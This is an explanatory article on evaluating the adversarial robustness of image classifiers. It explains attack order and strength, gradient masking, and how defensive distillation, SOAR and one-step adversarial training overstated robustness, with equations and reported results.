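# Testing adversarial robustness with attacks of different order and strength

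## What a robustness score measures and what the order of an attack means

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a coarser change that left the digits readable raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed in this way, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong.

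Many proposed defences followed, and researchers usually summarise each one with a single score, the share of test inputs that the defended model still gets right under some attack. The practice has lasted, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes accuracy under one fixed attack as the typical measure. This score depends on the attack as well as the model. A high score may mean that the model is hard to fool or that the attack is weak, and the score alone doesn't show which.

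### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which describes the attacker the claim is supposed to hold against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

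An attacker usually wants the model to give any wrong label, though some need a particular one, as when a malware author needs the label "harmless". A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has access to its outputs at most. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

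The threat model limits the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed. An altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example only if its distance from the original x is at most ε. For images, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Evaluators commonly set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

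Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a budget, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited. They argue that it still gives a definite claim to test, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, for a fixed budget, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* permitted change, which makes it hard to measure.

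### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy has a mathematical counterpart, the adversarial risk. Write ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and m(x′) for the model's answer to an altered input x′. The adversarial risk is the expected maximum loss within the budget:

L = E [ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

The maximum is over every x′ within distance ε of the original x, and E is the average over inputs x with their correct labels y. If the loss is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is correct, L is one minus the robust accuracy.

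Nobody can compute that maximum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 levels lets each of them take up to 17 values, so the count of permitted versions of one picture can have 3,780 digits. Evaluators run an attack instead, a procedure that searches this space, and they measure the loss at whatever point the search returns. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the result a surrogate for the true risk:

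L̂ = E [ ℓ(m(a(x)), y) ]

Here a(x) is the altered input that the attack a returns for x. For each input, the loss at a(x) cannot exceed the largest loss possible within the budget, so the average loss L̂ cannot exceed L. An attack therefore understates the risk unless it finds a worst case for every input, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Testing with a weak attack always overestimates a model's robustness, and using more images does not reduce this bias. Ordinary test error is different because a finite test set can make it too high or too low, and the discrepancy shrinks as the test set grows.

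A robustness score can greatly overstate how robust a model is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell those images apart, so the true robust accuracy had to be far lower than 70%.

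A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no adversarial example exists for given inputs. With such a proof, the lower bound can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their combined attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. No useful proof is available for most networks, so they have only the upper bound.

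Uesato and colleagues give the shortfall a name. The *obscurity* of a model to an attack is the true risk minus the measured risk:

Obscurity = L − L̂

Obscurity is large when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Since L is unknown, obscurity is unknown too, but a better attack gives a lower bound on it. If a second attack measures a risk 10 points higher than the first, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 10 points. This is also why a defence is much easier to refute than to establish, since one successful attack is enough to refute it, while a failed attack leaves the bound unchanged.

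### Zeroth, first and second order

An attack's order describes what information it uses from the model. A zeroth-order attack uses only the model's outputs. A first-order attack follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input were individually increased slightly. A second-order attack also uses curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the input changes.

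The simplest first-order attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. They treat the loss near x as if it were a flat slope. On a flat slope each pixel contributes independently, so the best use of an ℓ∞ budget is to push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient at x, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The attack works because images have thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see in any one pixel add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack changes the score by ε·m·n. FGSM finds the worst case exactly for logistic regression, because the score is linear in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell threes from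 sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a slope measured at x may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the gradient afresh before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget as a rule. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Evaluators often begin from a random point within the budget, and may repeat the whole run from several such points and keep the best result. (The "descent" in the name is a matter of sign: raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

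A zeroth-order attack works without access to the model's gradients. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate a slope by finite differences, comparing the scores at two nearby points and dividing by the distance between them. Estimating a single CIFAR-10 gradient this way, one input value at a time, takes thousands of evaluations, while a white-box attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Practical versions such as SPSA, which later sections cover, therefore perturb all the pixels at once in random directions. Other zeroth-order attacks try random changes and keep those that help, or use only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks need orders of magnitude more queries than white-box ones, and that over 100,000 queries is not unusual.

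In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Making the examples may take many gradients, but they are gradients of the first model. The attacker takes only outputs from the model under test, which is why Mądry and colleagues count transfer attacks as "zero order" attacks too.

Second-order attacks are rarer. The case for them starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in loss for a small perturbation r as

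∇ℓ(x)·r + ½ rᵀHr

with H for the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Where the gradient vanishes, only the curvature term remains, and *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) builds an attack on it for networks whose training has made the gradient uninformative. Working out the best direction from the full Hessian takes time that grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so that attack settles for a random approximation. The method in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) gets by with products of the Hessian and a vector, which are much cheaper than the Hessian itself.

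### Order is not strength

The three orders classify attacks by the information they use, but an attack that uses more information is not necessarily stronger. An attack's strength is how close it comes to finding every adversarial example that exists. For example, one FGSM step and a thousand PGD steps are both first-order, but they can give very different robustness scores for the same model.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. All three attacks had the same budget and used the same kind of information. The network's obscurity to FGSM, as defined above, is therefore at least 10.3 points, and a test that used only FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least that much. Carlini and colleagues add that FGSM was designed to demonstrate that networks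 behave almost linearly, not to measure robustness.

The number of steps in an attack does not measure its strength. Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack this way, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, often at a suboptimal point. Their version of PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack, lowered the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues from the reported 47.04% to 44.75%, and a variant with a different loss function lowered it to 44.28%. However, Carlini and colleagues know of cases where gradient descent needed as many as a million steps.

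Using a higher-order attack does not reliably help either. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), second-order attacks were weaker than variations of gradient attacks. One suggested reason is that the Hessian in these experiments has a rank of at most ten, so it gives information about very few directions, and the numerical solver did not work well with it. Another is that the most effective attack moves the input towards the decision boundary, which may not be the direction that raises the loss most.

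Another, more basic obstacle is that many networks are piecewise linear. As *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) notes, the second derivatives of such a network's logits (its class scores before they become probabilities) are zero, so curvature shows up only when one compares points some distance apart.

### What it means when the attack with less information succeeds

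An attack's order does not determine its strength, but running attacks of several orders is still useful because it allows an inference that comes up in almost every later case. This inference has three premises.

1. An attacker who has gradients also has the outputs, and is free to ignore the gradients.
2. With enough effort and a competent search, an attack that uses gradients should therefore do no worse than one that does not, on the same model and within the same budget.
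3. On the model under test, the zeroth-order attack found adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

The gradient attack therefore failed, and a problem with the gradients is a likely cause. The usual suspected problem is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from the design of the defence, and they list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones among its characteristic signs.

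The first premise is true by definition. The third is an observation that anyone can check by feeding the altered input to the model. On its own, it shows that the gradient attack missed some adversarial examples, so the accuracy under that attack is too high as a measure of robustness. Why the attack missed them is still an open question, and the answer depends entirely on the second premise.

That premise treats what is true of attackers as true of attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a particular run of PGD, with 20 steps and one loss function, can miss adversarial examples that a random search would find. The run may have stopped too early, taken steps of the wrong size or started from an unlucky point. Carlini and colleagues say that no attack is strongest on every model.

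This complicates the interpretation of results on MNIST. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack, which uses random search, and three gradient-based attacks on nine MNIST models. Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on eight and tied on the ninth. On a model by Mądry and colleagues, it left 88.56% accuracy, about two points below the 90.57% left by the best gradient-based attack. That gap could reflect mild gradient masking. But when Mądry and colleagues tested their own MNIST network with 100-step PGD, increasing the number of random starts from one to twenty lowered its accuracy by more than that, from 91.8% to 89.3%. A two-point gap therefore seems too small to establish masking before someone has tried stronger gradient-based attacks.

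The effort of the zeroth-order attack matters just as much, because a weak one will lose to PGD whether or not masking is present. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier that gets 75% of clean images right. With few queries per step, SPSA reduced its accuracy to 29%, while ZOO, another gradient-free method, reduced it only to 72%. With 32 times as many queries per step, SPSA reduced it to 0% and ZOO to 10%. An evaluator who had run only the attacks with few queries would have seen the gradient attack do better, as it should, but learned almost nothing from the comparison.

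If a lower-order attack clearly beats a gradient attack, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack's score overstates the model's robustness. But the model may still not be robust when the gradient attack wins, because both attacks may have failed. Carlini and colleagues note that models which randomise their behaviour often defeat gradient-free attacks as well. The later cases largely test the second premise, that someone has made enough effort, with a suitable search, for the comparison to be valid.

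### A staircase

A classifier with a single input number illustrates the inference. Its score is floor(10x)/10, which rounds x down to the nearest tenth, and its label flips when the score reaches 0.5. The input x = 0.45 has a score of 0.4, and a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker choose any value from 0.35 to 0.55.

The score is a step function, and the input 0.45 lies in the middle of a step, where the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns 0.45 unchanged. PGD started from the same point stays there even after a thousand steps. A second-order attack does no better, because the curvature is zero too. Yet the input 0.55 is within the budget, and its score of 0.5 flips the label.

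Trained networks can be just as flat even when their design includes no rounding. When a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer stores it as zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this in classifiers for voting data and attributes it to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again, without changing any of the network's decisions.

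In the staircase example, a zeroth-order attacker can estimate the slope with a finite difference. With a width of 0.001, the attacker compares the scores at 0.450 and 0.451. Both are 0.4, so the estimated slope is zero, the same as the gradient. With a width of 0.1, the attacker compares the scores at 0.45 and 0.55, which are 0.4 and 0.5. The estimated slope is now 1, and a step of 0.1 in that direction flips the label. Uesato and colleagues draw the same contrast for real networks between an exact gradient, which describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, and a finite difference, which measures change over a distance.

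Random search would also succeed. A quarter of the permitted interval lies at or above 0.5, so ten random guesses find an adversarial example about 94% of the time. This works largely because there is only one dimension. If ten numbers all had to land in the top quarter of their ranges, a random guess would succeed less than once in a million tries.

Although the gradient attack failed here, a white-box attacker can also succeed. Anyone who can read the formula can see that floor(10x)/10 stays close to x, use the slope of x instead of the slope of floor(10x)/10, and reach 0.55 directly.

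Suppose that test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the classifier labels all of them correctly, and that the correct label for an altered input is the label of the original. Every input from 0.4 up to 0.6 can cross the boundary within the budget, so the true robust accuracy is 80%. FGSM measures 100%, so the staircase's obscurity to FGSM is 20 points. The wide finite difference finds every vulnerable input and measures 80%. The narrow one succeeds only for inputs within 0.001 of the edge of a step, so it measures 99.8%. An evaluator who tried only FGSM and the narrow finite difference would get nearly identical results from attacks of two different orders, and both results would be about 20 points too high.

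## Defensive distillation: zero gradients exposed by transferred attacks

The staircase classifier was flat because its formula included rounding. Defensive distillation made ordinary neural networks almost as flat through training alone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and took the vanishing gradients as a sign of robustness. They reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, other researchers had developed an attack against it that succeeded on every image they tried.

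### How the defence trains a network

Researchers first used distillation to compress large networks. They trained a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one, because probabilities carry more information than labels. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1 show that a badly written 7 resembles a 1, which the label "7" does not. Papernot and colleagues wanted to make a network resist attacks rather than shrink it, so they gave both networks the same design.

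The defence relies on a temperature T in the softmax, the function that turns a network's logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The usual softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, and a lower one concentrates them on the class with the largest logit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
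3. Train a second network on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues argued that large gradients make a network easy to attack, and showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes every derivative of the softmax output smaller. They expected training to store this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1, but wrote that this part of the argument needed more formal analysis.

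Their main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a first-order attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They let it alter at most 112 input values and tried to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine wrong classes. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.45% on MNIST. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

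Both attacks follow gradients, and the original experiments had already shown that distillation could shrink these to nearly zero on most test images. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues interpreted this as a large drop in the network's sensitivity to its input.

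### Why the gradient becomes zero

The argument about derivatives assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. A network that has to give confident answers after its logits are divided by 100 can learn logits 100 times larger. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

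Suppose there are two classes, and during training the correct logit leads the wrong one by 5 after the division. The wrong class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. At test time the logits are not divided, so the lead is 500 and the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability of the wrong class as 0 and that of the correct class as 1.

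Most gradient attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class. At T = 1 its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ℓ(x) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇zᵢ(x)

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With the stored probabilities, each bracket is exactly zero, so the whole gradient is zero however steeply the logits themselves change. FGSM returns the original image, as it did on the staircase. A merely tiny gradient would not have this effect, since FGSM uses only signs. In 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, the same network would give FGSM a direction again.

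None of this makes the image harder to misclassify, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. If a change to the image closes a gap of 5 between two logits, the same change closes a gap of 500 in a network whose logits are all 100 times larger.

The attacker can avoid the problem by leaving out the softmax. The difference between the wrong logit and the correct one has the gradient ∇z_wrong − ∇z_correct, which has no probability factor that could round to zero. Scaling the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times larger but doesn't change its signs. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax also works in this example, because it restores the lead of 5.

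### How attackers got past the defence

The first successful attacks used gradients from a different network instead of repairing the distilled network's own. An attacker with no access to a model's parameters can train a substitute, a separate network that imitates the model's answers, and use the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced this approach against defences that mask gradients and found that it evaded defensive distillation. The substitute has ordinary logits, so its gradients don't vanish, and the examples they produce often fool the distilled network too. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extends this argument to any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

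Papernot and colleagues knew that adversarial examples transfer between models. They cited this as a reason to assume an attacker with full access, since anyone without access could attack a copy. Against defensive distillation, however, attacking a copy worked better than running a standard gradient attack on the network itself.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents a later zeroth-order attack, the Boundary Attack, which needs only predicted labels and no second model. The paper reports that the attack broke distilled networks on which FGSM failed. By the inference set out earlier, these results already show that the gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner showed the reason by fixing the gradient attacks.

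Carlini and Wagner's first fix, published in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), was to modify JSMA by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time. The higher success rate doesn't show that distillation made the network less robust, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but there was no sign that distillation gave any protection.

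JSMA also shows that using the logits is not enough. The original version used them and still failed on distilled networks, because it gave every class equal weight. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had almost no chance of being predicted. Larger logits made these irrelevant changes larger too.

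A better loss compares the target class only with its strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimised

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here δ is the change to the image, t is the target class, and the constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. With κ = 0, the second term stops decreasing once the target has the largest logit. A larger κ requires a wider lead. This was one of seven loss functions they compared. Cross-entropy, the one most often suggested in earlier work, performed worst. Even on undefended networks, its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked for the whole search.

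With this loss they found a targeted adversarial example for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They counted a success however large the change was, so the 100% success rate doesn't by itself measure robustness within a budget. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel for randomly chosen target classes averaged 0.18 on MNIST and 0.023 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for undistilled networks. The averages for distilled networks are below the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10.

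Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean size of the change that fooled the network rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. Distilled CIFAR-10 networks may have been somewhat harder to fool, but by far less than one would expect from the earlier drop in attack success from 88% to 5%.

Zero gradients explain most of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. Dividing the logits by T should give FGSM a usable gradient, yet FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't say why. This may be partly because a single step is a poor way to reach a chosen class. On their undistilled MNIST network, FGSM reached a random target for only 42% of images, whatever the step size. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that TGSM, a gradient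 attack much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's, did get past distillation.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade their defence. They attributed this to gradient masking and tested a revised version with adversarial examples transferred from both undefended and defended networks.

### The same pattern in SOAR

Papernot also co-authored a later defence with a similar fault, which this time the researchers found themselves. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) added a penalty to the training loss so that a network would learn to resist attack without training on adversarial examples. The penalty estimates how far the loss could rise within the budget from the gradient and the curvature, the same two terms that second-order attacks use.

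In the first version, which they call zero-initialised, they computed both terms at the unaltered image. They used logistic regression to show what can go wrong. With f for the predicted probability of class 1, y for the correct label (0 or 1), w for the weights and d for the number of inputs, the penalty is

ε√d · |f − y| · ‖w‖ + ½ dε² · f(1 − f) · ‖w‖²

A confident, correct prediction makes |f − y| and f(1 − f) nearly zero, so the penalty almost disappears. With the dimensions and usual budget of CIFAR-10, SOAR's estimate covers changes up to a Euclidean distance of ε√d, or 1.74, which is more than enough to move an input across a decision boundary at a distance of 1. If the weights have length 1, the model gives that input's correct class a probability of 73% and the penalty is 0.76. Making every weight 20 times larger leaves the boundary where it was but reduces the penalty to about 0.000001.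 Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the model overconfident, as distilled networks were.

The CIFAR-10 networks behaved as this calculation suggests. The zero-initialised network assigned its top class an average probability of 99.99% on test images, compared with 70.33% for a network given ordinary adversarial training (on PGD examples). Ma and colleagues then attacked each network using 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, first using the network's own gradients and then using examples generated on a separately trained, undefended network.

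| Training method | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | Non-zero gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, zero-initialised | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% | 1,043 |
| SOAR, random start | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% | not given |
| SOAR, one PGD step | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% | 3,069 |
| Adversarial training | 80.64% | 42.86% | 77.19% | 3,072 |

Transferred examples within the same budget reduced the zero-initialised network's accuracy to 2.86%, although it had looked about twice as robust as the adversarially trained network under white-box PGD alone. PGD had therefore overstated its robustness by at least 86 percentage points. Ma and colleagues took the gap as evidence of gradient masking.

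They also looked for the cause in the gradients. A zero gradient entry gives PGD no direction in which to change that input value. On average, all 3,072 entries were non-zero in the adversarially trained network, compared with only 1,043 in the zero-initialised SOAR network. The average doesn't show whether two thirds of the entries were zero for every image or all of them were zero for some images, but PGD had far less information in either case.

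They fixed this by computing the penalty at a point where the network was less confident. They started from a random point near the image, took one PGD step, and measured the gradient and curvature there, so the penalty kept its effect during training. Almost all the gradient entries became nonzero again, and white-box PGD once again did more damage than transferred examples, as it should. Clean accuracy fell by nearly four points. The white-box score fell by 33 points, mostly because the earlier score had overstated the network's robustness.

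### When a transferred attack fails

A transferred example that fools a model is a real adversarial example, even though it was made on another model. If transferred examples fail, the target model may be robust, or it may just differ too much from the model used to make them.

The linear model of the previous section, where FGSM changes the score by ε·m·n, shows how much this matters. If all its weights have the same size, and the attacker uses another model's gradient whose signs agree with the target's in a share a of the inputs, the change is

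ε · m · n · (2a − 1)

Agreement on 60% of the signs gives a fifth of the full effect. At 50%, the transferred attack has no effect, even on an undefended target. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) suggests that transfer works in practice because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries. The degree of similarity varies from pair to pair.

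The repaired SOAR network had 87.95% clean accuracy. PGD examples from an undefended network of the same design lowered its accuracy to 79.25%, while examples from a larger, wider network lowered it only to 86.35%. Testing with only the wider network would have revealed almost no weakness.

The same doubt applies to a result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Adversarial examples made on a substitute model fooled a defended model at rates of up to 71.25% when the defence covered changes of 0.15, but stopped working when it covered changes of 0.3. The paper attributes this to robustness to larger changes. That may be right, but the second model could also have become less like the substitute.

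Adversarial examples are more likely to transfer if the evaluator uses several source models or pushes the examples well past the source model's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner did the latter by raising κ, and their examples from an undefended network transferred to the distilled one. They argue that anyone proposing a defence should show that it stops such examples.

The repaired SOAR network passed its transfer tests but was much less robust than it appeared. SimBA, a zeroth-order attack that uses the model's scores, left it with 68.57% accuracy, which did not indicate a weakness. Square Attack, also zeroth-order, left 35.94%, while an improved PGD with cross-entropy left 53.40%, so an output-only attack again beat a gradient attack, by 17 points. A gradient attack with a scale-free loss on the logits then left 18.25%, less than half the 38.99% that the adversarially trained network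 kept under the same attack.

Ma and colleagues accept that some masking may remain. They also suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, or that its estimate of the loss is accurate only for smaller budgets. They don't regard SOAR as a failed defence. If its robustness came only from masking, one would expect SimBA and Square Attack to reduce its accuracy to zero, and neither did. But accuracy under those two attacks is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Their own results with a Euclidean budget of 1.74 also weaken the argument, because Square Attack left accuracy at 21.34% while the gradient attack on the logits left it at 0.97%.

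## Models trained on one-step attacks

Training on one-step attacks can produce a network whose gradients point in the wrong direction for an attack. These gradients have an ordinary size, unlike the near-zero gradients left by defensive distillation and the first version of SOAR. FGSM then fails, and because it is also the attack used in training, its failure looks like successful training.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

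Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Ideally it would minimise the adversarial risk L, but in practice it minimises L̂, the risk measured by running an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to generate the examples in 2014. PGD is a better attack, but training with N steps of it is roughly N times slower than ordinary training. A later section covers PGD as a training method.

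Rearranging the earlier definition of obscurity shows what can go wrong:

L̂ = L − obscurity

Training can lower L̂ by making the network more robust, which reduces L, or by making FGSM worse at finding adversarial examples, which increases the obscurity. The second is possible because the network's weights determine the gradient that FGSM follows. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize the training loss either way. They related the second solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

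A small example shows how a network can do this. Suppose there are two classes, the budget is 8 brightness levels, and the loss after moving t levels in the direction FGSM chooses is

ℓ(t) = t(8 − t)/16

The loss rises at first, so the FGSM direction is sensible. But FGSM moves the full 8 levels in one step, and the loss there is back to zero. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches t = 2 and then t = 4, where the loss is 1 and the correct class has a probability of only 37%. The predicted label is wrong everywhere between about 1.8 and 6.2 levels, but training only at t = 8 would provide no signal to correct it.

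### One-step, random-start and transferred attacks in 2017

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 16/256. They used an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on a variant of FGSM that moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They also trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The table gives their error rates as accuracies.

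| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| One step | 30.4% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% | 62.5% |
| Two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% | 58.4% |
| Strongest of 20 transferred attacks | 48.8% | 59.2% | 65.5% |

The Inception v3 network lost fewer than 5 points of accuracy under the one-step attack it had trained on. The random-start attack also computes only one gradient and stays within the same budget. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half to follow the gradient at the new point. This reduced accuracy to 35.2%, so at least 38 points of the network's accuracy under the plain one-step attack came from obscured gradients.

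On the same network, the random-start attack even beat an attack that took two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients near the original image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step attack did slightly more damage than the random-start attack.

The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the one trained on one-step attacks, which also supports the idea that the loss surface bends close to each image. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10), so this training, unlike distillation, did not flatten the surface.

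The transferred attacks also lowered accuracy more than the white-box one-step attack did. By the inference in the first section, this shows that the gradient attack had missed adversarial examples. The network's gradients were still useful, since the random-start attack used gradients measured a short distance from the original image and left accuracy 24 points lower than the best transferred attack did. The premise about effort failed, because a single step from the original image was too weak a search.

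As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot change. This raised the Inception ResNet v2's accuracy under the strongest transferred attack from 65.5% to 73.0%, and the network finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition that used transferred attacks. However, white-box attacks with a random start or several steps worked about as well as before, which an evaluator who relied on transferred attacks would have missed.

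### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training became popular again when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast is better than free* that it could work nearly as well as PGD training if each attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. They also identified a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, which may explain why earlier attempts had gone wrong. During training, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero while it still resists FGSM.

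The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
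| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, since the two collapsed networks have clean accuracy about as high as any in the table. But one-step training doesn't always fail. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to prove a robust accuracy of 96.8% at a budget of 0.1 for a small MNIST network trained with random-start FGSM, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network.

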